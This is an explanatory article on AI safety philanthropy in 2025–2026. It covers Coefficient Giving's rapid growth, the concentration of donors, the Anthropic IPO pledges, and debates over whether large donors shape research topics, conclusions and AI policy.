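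Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts the organization's funding for technical AI safety, security and field-building at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and forecasts more than $1 billion for 2026. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. In March, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, had warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026.

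Coefficient gives two main reasons for the hurry. Its staff think AI that transforms the world could arrive within a few years. They also expect a wave of new donors and want organisations to be big enough to use the money when it comes, since hiring and planning take time however large the budget.

A few very large grants account for much of the increase. The largest is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be working against their users, will get more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, will get $68 million over three years. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman got $10 million to start an institute that draws top mathematicians into AI safety. Coefficient approved his grant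 12 days after first talking to him.

Several of these grants run for years, and Coefficient counts each one in full in the year it commits the money. The 2026 figure therefore overstates what researchers can spend in 2026, and a lower figure for 2027 would not necessarily mean that anyone's budget had fallen.

Coefficient says it now has more money than its staff can give away. Muehlhauser estimated that a new grantmaker would give away at least $30 million in the first year, and that without that hire the money would usually go unspent for another year. A commenter who has sometimes worked as a temporary grantmaker for Tallinn's fund found this hard to believe. He said he could name five good organisations that could each use another $10 million, and that Tallinn's fund gives away millions after a month or two of part-time investigation.

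Muehlhauser answered that responding to applications is the easy part. His team increasingly decides what is missing, finds someone to start it, and funds it, which takes far more work per dollar. He added that some good groups have funding gaps because they want a second funder, and money from anyone other than Coefficient is scarcer.

### The other grantmakers

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest on the EA Forum, collects rough figures for the main grantmakers. Many of these figures are best guesses based on public statements.

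| Grantmaker | Where the money comes from, or what it is | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | Rich donors whom it advises | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Tallinn | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | A Swiss nonprofit that also invests | $30 million | $100 million |
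| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10 million | $20 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | A stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250 million |
| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | $0 | $20 million |
| Four smaller funds | Various | $19 million | About $23 million |

The bulletin's figure for Coefficient, $400 million, is higher than Coefficient's own $351 million because it includes all public grants from two Coefficient funds. Those funds cover somewhat more than the three kinds of work counted in the $351 million.

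Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund made 89 grants in 2025, and it brings in temporary grantmakers for each round. Tallinn has published his priorities, several of which would restrict AI, including speed limits, liability laws, certified data centres and off-switches. These are unusual priorities for an early investor in both DeepMind and Anthropic. The fund was once one of the few alternatives to Open Philanthropy, but it has not grown with the field, and its expected 2026 total is about 3 per cent of Coefficient's. Tallinn and Moskovitz both give money to Lightcone Commons, a new fund that uses the same grantmaking method and plans four rounds a year.

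Longview's rise from $60 million to $350 million may turn out to be smaller, because the bulletin got the second figure by doubling the total for the first half of the year. Longview mostly advises clients on which grants to make, so its row combines several donors, any of whom could leave without the others.

The OpenAI Foundation is potentially much larger. *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (Taylor, 2025) put the nonprofit's planned stake in the company at more than $100 billion. Its first $50 million programme was for AI literacy, community projects and economic opportunity, which have little to do with catastrophe. The foundation has since said that it will give away $1 billion across all its causes in 2026. By the bulletin's guess, a quarter of that, or $250 million, will go to "AI resilience", which includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well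 as the safety of models. Only part of the $250 million would therefore count strictly as AI safety money. The bulletin lists two foundation staff for AI resilience, compared with 70 at Coefficient.

The Future of Life Institute, which is missing from the table, received a fortune in cryptocurrency. In 2021 the makers of SHIB, a joke cryptocurrency, sent Vitalik Buterin a huge quantity of it without his asking, and he gave part of it to the institute. According to MEXC, his gift was worth $500 million, more than Coefficient committed to AI in 2025. The institute spends money on its own campaigns as well as on grants. Buterin later had doubts about the campaigning but could not take back any of the money.

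Governments pay too. In 2023 Britain put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, and in 2025 the institute launched a £15 million programme of grants for outside research on alignment. The institute also tests companies' models with a government behind it, which private donors cannot easily buy. But it has to compete for staff with privately funded employers. Coefficient's grant to Irving's new organisation is larger than the institute's founding budget.

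The frontier AI companies probably spend more on safety than any of these funders, though they rarely report it separately from their other research. Berger writes that people Coefficient tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at a big AI company. At $1 million each, 200 such researchers would cost a company $200 million a year, before computing costs.

### How concentrated is the money?

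Donor concentration is the share of a field's money that comes from its few largest donors. The calculation below uses the bulletin's figures. For two small funds with only one annual figure, it assumes the same amount in both years.

| | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $554 million | $1,793 million |
| Largest funder's share | 72% | 56% |
| Top three funders' share | 89% | 89% |
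| What remains if the largest leaves | $154 million | $793 million |

Using Coefficient's own lower figure for 2025 barely changes the result. The largest funder then accounts for 70 per cent of the total and the top three for 88 per cent. Some money is counted twice, for instance when Coefficient funds a group that then makes its own grants.

If Moskovitz and Tuna had stopped giving in 2025, the field would have lost almost three-quarters of its grant money. The 2026 forecast without Coefficient is $793 million, more than the whole field received in 2025, but $600 million of that comes from the estimates for Longview and the OpenAI Foundation. If neither gives more than it did in 2025, the total without Coefficient would be $253 million.

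These shares are for grantmakers, and the shares for the donors behind them are slightly different. About a fifth of Coefficient's money in 2025 came from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna. If the same was true of its AI grants, the two supplied 58 per cent of the 2025 total through Coefficient, rather than 72. But Moskovitz also gives some money directly, such as his $10 million for MIRI, and some through Lightcone Commons.

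The sources missing from the table matter more. If the Future of Life Institute spends Buterin's gift evenly over ten years, and governments spent $100 million in 2025, Coefficient's share for that year falls from 72 to 57 per cent. If companies also spent $1 billion on safety, it falls to 23 per cent. The government and company amounts are guesses, chosen to show how much Coefficient's share depends on them.

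The relevant percentage depends on who needs the money. A young researcher who would be happy at Google DeepMind or in the British civil service could be paid by several organisations, so the lower figure describes her position better. A nonprofit that wants to criticise Google DeepMind cannot apply to its safety team for money, so its figure is close to 72 per cent. Neither percentage measures how far this dependence changes what people study.

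The field was much smaller in 2022, when FTX briefly became its second large source of money. The Future Fund awarded about $20 million for AI in its first four months, a pace of $60 million a year. That is more than Tallinn's fund gave in 2025, but Coefficient now commits as much in an average month. When FTX failed, its grantees could turn to essentially one other funder, Open Philanthropy, which had just paused most new commitments. A group that lost a funder of that size today would have a better chance of replacing it, unless the funder was Coefficient.

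### The money from Anthropic

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026 and listed them the next day. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* values the company at around $1.5 trillion. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that existing shareholders sold only 23.65 million of the 980 million shares on offer, which matches the combined sales of the seven co-founders, who sold 3,378,378 each. At $83 a share, each founder raised about $280 million and kept shares worth nearly $20 billion.

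Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued the pledge at $37.8 billion when the company was worth much less. At the offering price, it was worth $112 billion. The shares closed their first day of trading at $97.17, which added roughly another $19 billion on paper, enough to fund Coefficient's AI grants for nearly two decades at the 2026 rate.

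| Source | Size | What has happened so far |
|---|---|---|
| Seven founders | 80% of their equity, about $112 billion | They have made a pledge that is not legally binding |
| Employees | Perhaps $23 billion | About half of the staff take part in a matching scheme |
| Anthropic's matching shares | More than 550 million shares, about $53 billion | The company has reserved them |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of the company, about $80 billion | The company has committed the shares and controls the fund |

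The founders' figure comes from an Associated Press report carried in KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The estimates for employees, matching and the fund come from TechCrunch, as reported in UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. They are based on a share price of about $95, so the rows do not add up exactly. Anthropic says that, in total, roughly 20 per cent of its shares will go to the public good, according to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*.

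Anthropic matches the shares its employees donate to charity, adding three for every one from longer-serving staff and one for every one from newer staff. When a longer-serving employee gives $1 million in shares, charity therefore receives $4 million. The Public Benefit Fund also grows by up to another 2 per cent of the company each time the company's value rises by more than half. The first increase comes at a share price of about $124.50.

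Very little of this money has reached a charity that can spend it. Donor-advised funds, charitable accounts where the donor recommends grants but no longer owns the money, hold 4.6 million shares that Dario Amodei can still vote. Money can stay in such an account for years. The shares were worth about $384 million at the offering price, equal to around 2 per cent of his own stake. The Public Benefit Fund's first announced commitment was $200 million to study AI's effects on workers.

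Much of the delay comes from the lock-up, an agreement that stops insiders from selling as soon as a company lists. Employees could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day, and can sell another 35 per cent after the company reports its first results as a public company. After that they must schedule each sale in advance, often by 60 days. According to KSL, many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

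The founders have to wait longer. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, they can transfer up to 29 per cent of their holdings after the results for the first quarter of 2027, or 180 days after the prospectus if that comes sooner, so by mid-May at the latest. They can transfer the rest by about November 2027. The first release would be worth about $40 billion at the offering price, so from next summer the founders could outspend every existing AI safety funder if they chose to.

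Anthropic's seven founders could give away equity without giving up control of the company. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* describes a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, with a majority of the founders deciding how it is voted. Fortune noted in October 2026 that they would keep this share even if they gave away 80 per cent of their equity.

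Nobody knows how much will go to AI safety. TechCrunch's interviews with staff and institutions suggest that organisations linked to effective altruism and AI safety will do well. If the founders spent 1 per cent of their pledge on AI safety each year, they would match Coefficient's whole AI budget. But the pledge does not specify a cause, and global health and animal charities are also preparing for the money.

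There are good reasons to doubt the largest forecasts. Coefficient notes that three-quarters of the richest American billionaires have given away less than 5 per cent of their wealth. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Musk gave OpenAI far less than he had promised. Anthropic's employees have a stronger incentive to give than most, because they lose the match if they don't, and they cannot take back shares they have put in a donor-advised fund. The founders' 80 per cent depends much more on whether all seven still want to give it away in ten years.

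### Is Anthropic the new FTX?

Effective altruists have "learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder", in KSL's paraphrase of Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a wild animal charity. The new money comes from thousands of people, but they mostly own the same asset, Anthropic stock. Moskovitz and Tuna were early investors in Anthropic too, and in 2025 moved their stake into a nonprofit so that they would not profit from it personally. Tallinn led the company's first funding round. A fall in Anthropic's price would therefore hit the new donors and, to some extent, the two best-known earlier funders at the same time. The OpenAI Foundation would be an unreliable fallback, since investors who lost faith in Anthropic would probably lose faith in OpenAI as well.

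In other ways the two cases are very different. FTX could give so much partly because it was using its customers' deposits, whereas Anthropic's founders and staff are giving away their own shares. If the share price collapses next year, a charity that has already sold its donated shares would not normally have to return the cash through a clawback, because the donor was solvent and had a right to make the gift. Anthropic is also a listed company that must publish its accounts, whereas Alameda's own staff once struggled to say how much money the firm had.

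The sums are also so large that much would remain after a crash. If Anthropic's shares lost 90 per cent of their offering price, the founders' pledge would still be worth about $11 billion, or 11 years of Coefficient's AI grants at the 2026 rate. Bankman-Fried lost what remained of his fortune within days in November 2022 because his companies owed more than they could pay. A founder who owns shares and has no debts would not end up owing customers billions, though he could still lose most of his wealth.

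The comparison best fits money that has not arrived, because researchers had also planned around Bankman-Fried's future grants. Coefficient is encouraging its grantees to expand before the new donors appear, and Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity. This is sensible if the donors arrive by 2028. Otherwise, Moskovitz and Tuna will have to support a much larger field alone or let it shrink.

Anthropic money also creates a conflict of interest that FTX money mostly did not. Bankman-Fried made his fortune from cryptocurrency, so a grantee could call for strict limits on AI without much affecting his ability to pay. If a group funded by Anthropic shares called for the same limits, it would be asking governments to slow down the company its budget depends on.

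## Do a few large donors decide what AI safety researchers study?

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who formerly co-led Google's Ethical AI team, thinks they do. In her 2022 WIRED essay *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, she wrote that effective altruism was "now driving the research agenda" in AI and setting off a race to build harmful systems.

Arguments like this often conflate three claims that need separate evidence: that donors made the field larger, that they chose its topics, and that they changed its conclusions. A cancer charity can double the number of cancer researchers without affecting which drugs they find to work. If it pays only for drug research, it also reduces the share of researchers who study prevention. If its grantees hide disappointing trials, it has corrupted the results, which is much worse.

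### Did the money make the field larger?

The best test would compare people who narrowly won a fellowship with people who narrowly missed one, and count how many in each group were working on AI safety five years later. No such study seems to exist, so the evidence is mostly about what donors intended and what happened next.

According to a 2023 Anchorage Daily News article, Open Philanthropy wanted young people to join the top AI companies and push for change from inside. In about a year and a half, AI safety clubs appeared on about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe, many led by students on Open Philanthropy fellowships. Besides pay, the fellowship gave an undergraduate leader $14,500 for health insurance and up to $100,000 a year for group expenses.

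Gabriel Mukobi, a Stanford student, announced his club with a drawing of a tree in which a broad group of students was the soil and the most promising would move through the roots and up the trunk. About 100 students had finished the club's discussion courses by mid-2023. Mukobi also wrote that the club would "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors", because some people thought the field was disreputable. This was one student's plan, but it shows how a club can narrow the range of opinion its members hear before any of them has done research.

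The donors did not create all of this interest. When Paul Edwards started helping with Stanford's class on human extinction in 2018, he expected students to worry about surveillance, misinformation and autonomous weapons, but some were already more worried about rogue AI. Mukobi found that idea hard to believe when he first heard it, but joining the effective altruism club and watching AI improve in 2022 helped persuade him.

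A donor can also enlarge a field by creating organisations. The donor has less influence over what gets studied if the founder already had the plan and would have found the money elsewhere. Geoffrey Irving was a well-known alignment researcher before Coefficient Giving funded Resolution, so the grant probably affected the size of his project more than its subject. Luke Muehlhauser's description of his team's work at Coefficient suggests that grantmakers can also influence the subject. If they first decide what is missing and then look for someone to start it, they are choosing the topic as well as paying for it.

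Donors clearly made the field larger. One grantmaker, funded by Moskovitz and Tuna, supplies most of the grants, so the nonprofit part of the field would probably be far smaller without them. Nobody can say how much larger they made the whole field, because ChatGPT would have drawn people into it anyway.

### Did donors choose the topics?

At the broadest level, a few large donors did decide what researchers studied. They paid for work on AI catastrophes when hardly anyone else would, and much less for work on the harms AI was already causing. Their influence on choices within AI safety, such as whether to study a model's internal workings or test its behaviour, is harder to trace.

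Every grantmaker influences what researchers study by accepting some proposals and rejecting others. Measuring that influence would require seeing the rejected proposals and finding out whether the applicants dropped their ideas or took them to another funder. Grantmakers rarely publish rejections, so outsiders mostly rely on complaints from rejected applicants.

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, has made the most specific complaint. *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (TimothyTelleenLawton, 2025) summarises his claim that Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, which put a "straight jacket" on what Open Philanthropy could fund. Habryka said a project had to be obviously safe for the donor's reputation, not merely safe. He is not a neutral witness, since his own organisation depends on donations and he has long been at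 odds with Open Philanthropy.

In at least one case, a large donor did decide what people study. In 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation that funded most of Open Philanthropy's grants, stopped funding several small areas, including research on whether digital minds could have moral status. Work on that subject has continued with money from other donors, including Longview's clients.

In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Muehlhauser complained of growing misconceptions about what his colleagues at Open Philanthropy would fund and why. He said the organization turned down most of what it saw, for many reasons, and that applicants usually guessed the reason wrong. A reader noticed that the post did not mention Good Ventures, and wondered whether the foundation was closed to policy work from the American centre-right. The question is fair, because a grantmaker's staff can have broad interests and still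 be unable to recommend something the donor dislikes.

Advisers also influence the donor. Moskovitz has written that his and Tuna's giving would have looked very different without Holden Karnofsky, particularly in farm animal welfare and AI, which he thinks other advisers probably wouldn't have mentioned. By his account, then, the AI agenda came from Karnofsky rather than from him. Power is no less concentrated as a result, but a few dozen professional grantmakers hold a good deal of it.

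Open Philanthropy's review of Musk's 2015 grants raised the concern that researchers might relabel old work as AI safety, but it did not count cases. Comparing a team's papers from before and after a grant would be a fairly easy way to count them. Relabelling makes donors look more powerful than they are, because total spending on AI safety rises while some of the research stays the same.

The label "AI safety" also matters, because it affects who thinks of applying. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) favor defining the field as research that aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI, which would include work on bias, privacy and misinformation. They note that people in the field often talk as if it were only about catastrophes from future systems.

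Open Philanthropy's spokesman Mike Levine partly agreed with this in 2023. He told the Anchorage Daily News that algorithmic racism deserved a strong response, and that it had the same cause as the larger risks: AI systems not behaving as their programmers intended. That is true of some cases, but a mortgage model that rejects black applicants because past lenders did may be doing what the bank built it to do, which was to copy past decisions, and research on making AI do what its makers intend will not fix that.

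In a July 2023 Science editorial, *AI safety on whose terms?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson argued that AI safety's mostly technical agenda could not answer the most important questions. They called for a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. Even a system that perfectly follows instructions can be dangerous if the wrong people give them. Lazar and Nelson also noted that companies were investing in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from current products, so private donors were not the only ones setting priorities.

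In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) blame the way donors weigh risks. If every future generation counts, they argue, even a 1 per cent chance of affecting humanity's survival outweighs any harm to people alive today. They say this approach favours dangers that are easy to model. Their example of a danger that is not easy to model is that human rights abuses weaken democracy, weak democracies fail to cooperate, and the world can no longer deal with existential threats. They also cite $336 million from Open Philanthropy for safety research focused on alignment.

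The criticism is right about the arithmetic but overstates how closely donors follow it. Moskovitz and Tuna pay for malaria nets, which donors who truly believed that the far future outweighed everything would not do. Many people who work on AI catastrophes expect them within decades, if at all, in which case most of the potential victims are already alive and the concern doesn't depend on counting future generations. AlgorithmWatch has a stronger point about the neglected chain of causes. The Future Fund listed concentration of power as one of its two main worries about advanced AI, but that is a narrower subject than the slow decay of institutions.

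In a 2024 article in First Monday, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres group seven movements under the name TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Longterm Wiki's *The TESCREAL Bundle* summarises their argument that these movements share roots in eugenics and use the promise of AGI to sell a utopia, at the risk of harming marginalised people. On this view, donors don't need to direct research because researchers already share their beliefs.

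Gebru ended her 2022 essay by praising Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation that built language technology for te reo Māori and licensed its data so that any benefit would go to Māori first. She contrasted its work with saving people from an apocalypse "imagined by the privileged few".

The TESCREAL argument is useful as history, because many of these people did read the same books and go to the same conferences, but it is much less useful for predicting what any of them will fund. Globaia, a website that lists the movements' leading figures, groups Yudkowsky, Tallinn, Thiel and Buterin under rationalism. Thiel has since turned against Yudkowsky, and Buterin has distanced himself from lobbying by an institute that Tallinn co-founded. Despite their common background in the 1990s, these men do not have a shared research agenda in 2026. The claim about eugenics, even if correct, would not settle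 whether an AI system could escape human control.

### Did the money change the conclusions?

Medicine has a good way of testing whether funding influences conclusions, because many researchers with different funders study the same drugs. A 2017 review by Cochrane, which pools medical evidence, found that industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices were about a third more likely than others to reach favourable conclusions. A similar test in AI safety would compare, for example, estimates of catastrophic risk by researchers with and without money from Coefficient, after adjusting for what they believed before any of them received it.

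Research on AI academics has not established whether funders decide what they study, either. For *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla looked up the funding of tenure-track AI faculty at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. More than half of those whose funding they could determine had received money from large technology companies. *The Grey Hoodie Project* also compares the companies' tactics with those of the tobacco industry. In *The Elephant in the Room* (2023), Mohamed Abdalla and other colleagues examined 78,187 papers on language processing and the CVs of 701 authors, and found that the technology industry's presence had grown by 180 per cent between 2017 and 2022.

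These studies measure how many researchers are exposed to company money, which is a reason to worry about influence but doesn't show that anyone changed a result. AI safety has the same problem, but its funding is more concentrated. An academic who offends Google can still apply to Microsoft or the government, but an AI safety nonprofit that offends its main funder has few others to apply to.

Self-censorship is hard to detect because, when it succeeds, it leaves no published criticism. Good evidence would be an anonymous survey, a series of drafts that became milder, or proof that a funder punished a critic. The best-documented case involves a paper that was published.

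*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) argued that existing methods for studying existential risk were not yet fit for purpose and might even increase harm. It mainly criticised what Cremer and Kemp called the techno-utopian approach, which they considered by far the most influential in the field. They thought this approach brought contested moral values into the analysis of risk without making them explicit, and that its proponents were too quick to dismiss the option of not building a dangerous technology.

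In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer wrote that the paper went through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, about half of whom she and Kemp had sought out as likely sceptics. She said the two of them lost "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors" while writing it. Some reviewers were generous and improved the argument. Others, often senior scholars, tried to stop publication, largely because they feared it would offend important funders such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer added that she and Kemp did not know whether the fear was justified.

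The funders replied in the comments. William MacAskill apologised for what the authors had been through and offered to find money for in-depth critiques of effective altruism and longtermism. A grantmaker who signed as Nick said he would not count such criticism as "a black mark" in any funding decision. An Open Philanthropy employee said whoever had predicted the funders' anger "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy", and the head of EA Funds said he was also interested in funding critiques.

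Some readers thought the authors were wrong to blame politics for the paper's bad reception. One said the paper was poorly argued because it took on too much at once, and asked whether the threat to funding was "real or imagined". The same reader thought funders had a right, and even a responsibility, to limit the reach of wrong arguments that would do harm. Several others found that alarming, and said people should answer bad ideas instead of suppressing them.

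No one in the exchange gave an example of a funder punishing a critic. But the senior scholars did pressure two junior colleagues on behalf of donors who apparently had not asked them to. Dependence on a few funders can therefore do damage even when the funders mean well. A public promise not to retaliate helps a little, though an applicant who is later turned down cannot know whether the funder kept it.

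Critics inside the movement made the complaint again after FTX collapsed. Cremer (2023), in *How effective altruists ignored risk*, described existential risk research as "funded, populated, and driven by EAs". A forum post, *EA is very open to some kinds of critique*, claimed that few deep critiques get funded and that grantmakers tend to have similar backgrounds and opinions. Neither source shows how many people applied for funding to write deep critiques, so readers can't tell whether grantmakers were biased or few critics applied.

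In 2021, Cremer and Kemp complained that the field hardly considered stopping a technology like AGI. By 2023, however, the Future of Life Institute was calling for a pause and Yudkowsky was campaigning for a halt, and Tallinn now lists several restrictions on AI among his funding priorities. If donors control what their grantees may think, it is hard to explain how an unfashionable idea gained this much support in two years, especially since Tallinn owned part of Anthropic.

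A funder doesn't need to change researchers' minds if it can choose to keep funding those who already agree with it. Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe the field as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied four of its practices: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. A student can read the community's books, follow its career advice into a job it recommends and then publish on its forums, meeting the same assumptions each time. Ahmed and colleagues think outsiders need to understand this culture to judge the community's claims.

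Their account fits what Edwards saw at Stanford. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* makes a similar point about researchers who built their own intellectual world outside universities, and perhaps gave up some of academia's strengths as well as its drawbacks. Competition probably adds to the pressure, because applicants have good reason to learn what their evaluators like. A contributor to *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting* worries that applying for grants, jobs, fellowships and even group houses can feel like a "cutthroat tournament".

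But every discipline trains people in its own assumptions, and that doesn't make most disciplines wrong. Ahmed and colleagues convincingly describe how beliefs spread through AI safety, but they don't show which beliefs would have been different with other donors.

In September 2022 the Future Fund offered large prizes to anyone who could change its mind about AI. It published Nick Beckstead's probabilities for three questions and how far an essay would have to move them to win.

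| Question | Beckstead's estimate | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, will losing control of it cause an existential catastrophe? | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| Will AGI arrive by 2043? | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| Will AGI arrive by 2100? | 60% | 30% | No such prize |

The team wrote that "all of this AI stuff" might be "a misguided sideshow", and that it wanted to find out before spending hundreds of millions of dollars. It acknowledged that entrants could reasonably doubt whether people who had already spent tens of millions would admit a mistake. A panel of superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting events, would therefore review some entries separately. If the panel thought the fund had wrongly rejected an essay in one of the large categories, its author would get at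 least $200,000.

This was an unusually serious attempt by a donor to pay people to refute its views, though its staff kept the final say on the largest prizes. It was never properly tested, because FTX went bankrupt six weeks before the deadline. Beckstead, who had resigned, added a note saying the prizes were very unlikely to be paid.

Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest in 2023, which it called the "spiritual successor" to the Future Fund's. It received 135 entries and gave six winners a total of $225,000. Schukraft lists the winning entries in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, and their titles are sceptical. One of the two $50,000 winners argued from financial markets that investors do not expect transformative AI within 30 years. The other argued that evolution gives no reason to expect an AI's abilities to suddenly outpace its good behaviour.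 Further prizes went to *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* and *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*.

Open Philanthropy gave another $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament in which superforecasters and specialists debated the risks to humanity's survival. The median superforecaster put the risk of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at about 0.4 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent for the median AI expert. Schukraft called the results the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's view of AI. Open Philanthropy had already recommended $6.3 million for the institute's later research.

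A sceptic could win money and respect from the field's largest donor, but it is less clear that a sceptic could change what the donor did. The judges warned that they did not endorse every argument in the winning essays, and Open Philanthropy's AI grants have grown rapidly since. Rapid progress in AI may well justify that growth, particularly since the essay about financial markets has aged badly. Still, prizes for criticism cost little compared with the grants they might redirect, and they are good publicity.

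AI safety specialists disagree with one another in private, which would be surprising if donors had imposed an official view. *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research group FAR.AI, reports interviews with 17 specialists between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven accepted, to some degree, the standard story in which an AI with the wrong goals takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Others worried more about extreme inequality, collapsing institutions or people gradually losing power. Asked about the movement's mistakes, they mentioned being too insular, relying too much on theory and supporting the leading AI companies. Some thought campaigning for a pause had been a mistake.

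The interviewer chose people partly for their range of opinions, so the sample exaggerates how divided the field is. It also included nobody from MIRI, because nobody there was available. Everyone interviewed already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. The interviews are good evidence that people in AI safety disagree about how a catastrophe might happen, but they can't show whether funding discourages the view that no catastrophe will happen.

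### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of prominent people published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public, and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

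Most of the specific complaints concern self-improvement and broken promises. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the company's filing for investors described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next, and that Claude was writing more than 90 per cent of the company's code by September. The signatories also object that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own if its safety measures fell short. The Center for AI Safety also alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York while supporting regulation in public.

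Anthropic did not immediately reply to The National for its article *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). Two months earlier, a spokesperson had said the company had been calling for regulation for several years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026).

The signatures are some of the best evidence that AI safety groups can attack their donors' investments. Moskovitz, Tuna and Tallinn were all early investors in Anthropic. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, signed five months after MIRI announced $10 million from Moskovitz. Geoffrey Irving signed within months of Coefficient's $160 million grant to Resolution. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute he and Tallinn helped found, also signed. Tegmark told The National that Anthropic's leaders warn of extinction in public but in private are "pedal to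 the metal".

These people may have been taking less of a risk than it seems. Moskovitz and Tuna no longer stand to profit personally from their Anthropic stake, Tallinn has voiced doubts about the company, and the Future of Life Institute has Buterin's money to fall back on. The signatories were also a very mixed group. Constantin (2026) points out in *'Not a safe AI company'* that they included Guillaume Verdon, who posts as Beff Jezos and wants AI to advance faster. Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded Anthropic's competitor xAI and has since left it, also signed.

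The Center for AI Safety has described its own role slightly inconsistently. Its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), said that it "joined" the coalition. Six days later, its newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), said that the Center led the statement, which by then had more than 1,000 signatures.

The Center for AI Safety's early money came from the field's usual donors. Besides the FTX money that the bankruptcy estate later investigated, it received about $5.2 million in general support from Open Philanthropy in November 2022 and about $4 million in 2023. It also raises money from the public, and asked readers for donations in its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. US charities do not have to publish their donors' names, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the Center's current budget comes from people with a stake in Anthropic or one of its rivals.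 The Center's strong criticism of one AI company's motives would be more convincing if it published a full list of its donors.

Soares, Irving and Tegmark all broke with Anthropic on the grounds that AI is extremely dangerous, a view their donors share. A harder test of independence from donors would be whether the head of a donor-funded AI safety group could say the danger was tiny and keep the grant. The essay winners received money for saying something close to that, but in one-off prizes rather than salaries. There is little evidence that donors bought particular findings. They probably made the field more worried on average, mainly by helping worried people stay in it, but nobody has measured the size of this effect.

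## How does billionaires' money shape public debate and law on AI?

In 2022 few congressional staff knew much about AI, so a donor could supply expertise cheaply. That summer Open Philanthropy paid for 15 fellows to work on AI or biosecurity in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. It had set aside nearly $3 million for them, or about $200,000 each. Four years later, two rival networks of AI donors spent more than $100 million on a single round of elections, and it isn't obvious that either got more for its money than Open Philanthropy did.

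### Fellows in Congress

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* covered the programme in its second year. Open Philanthropy had effectively created a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, to run it, and by the autumn of 2023 Horizon was paying more than a dozen AI fellows. A 1970 law lets nonprofits pay the salaries of people who work in Congress and federal agencies. Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, relied on three senators for AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow had gone straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license companies that build advanced AI.

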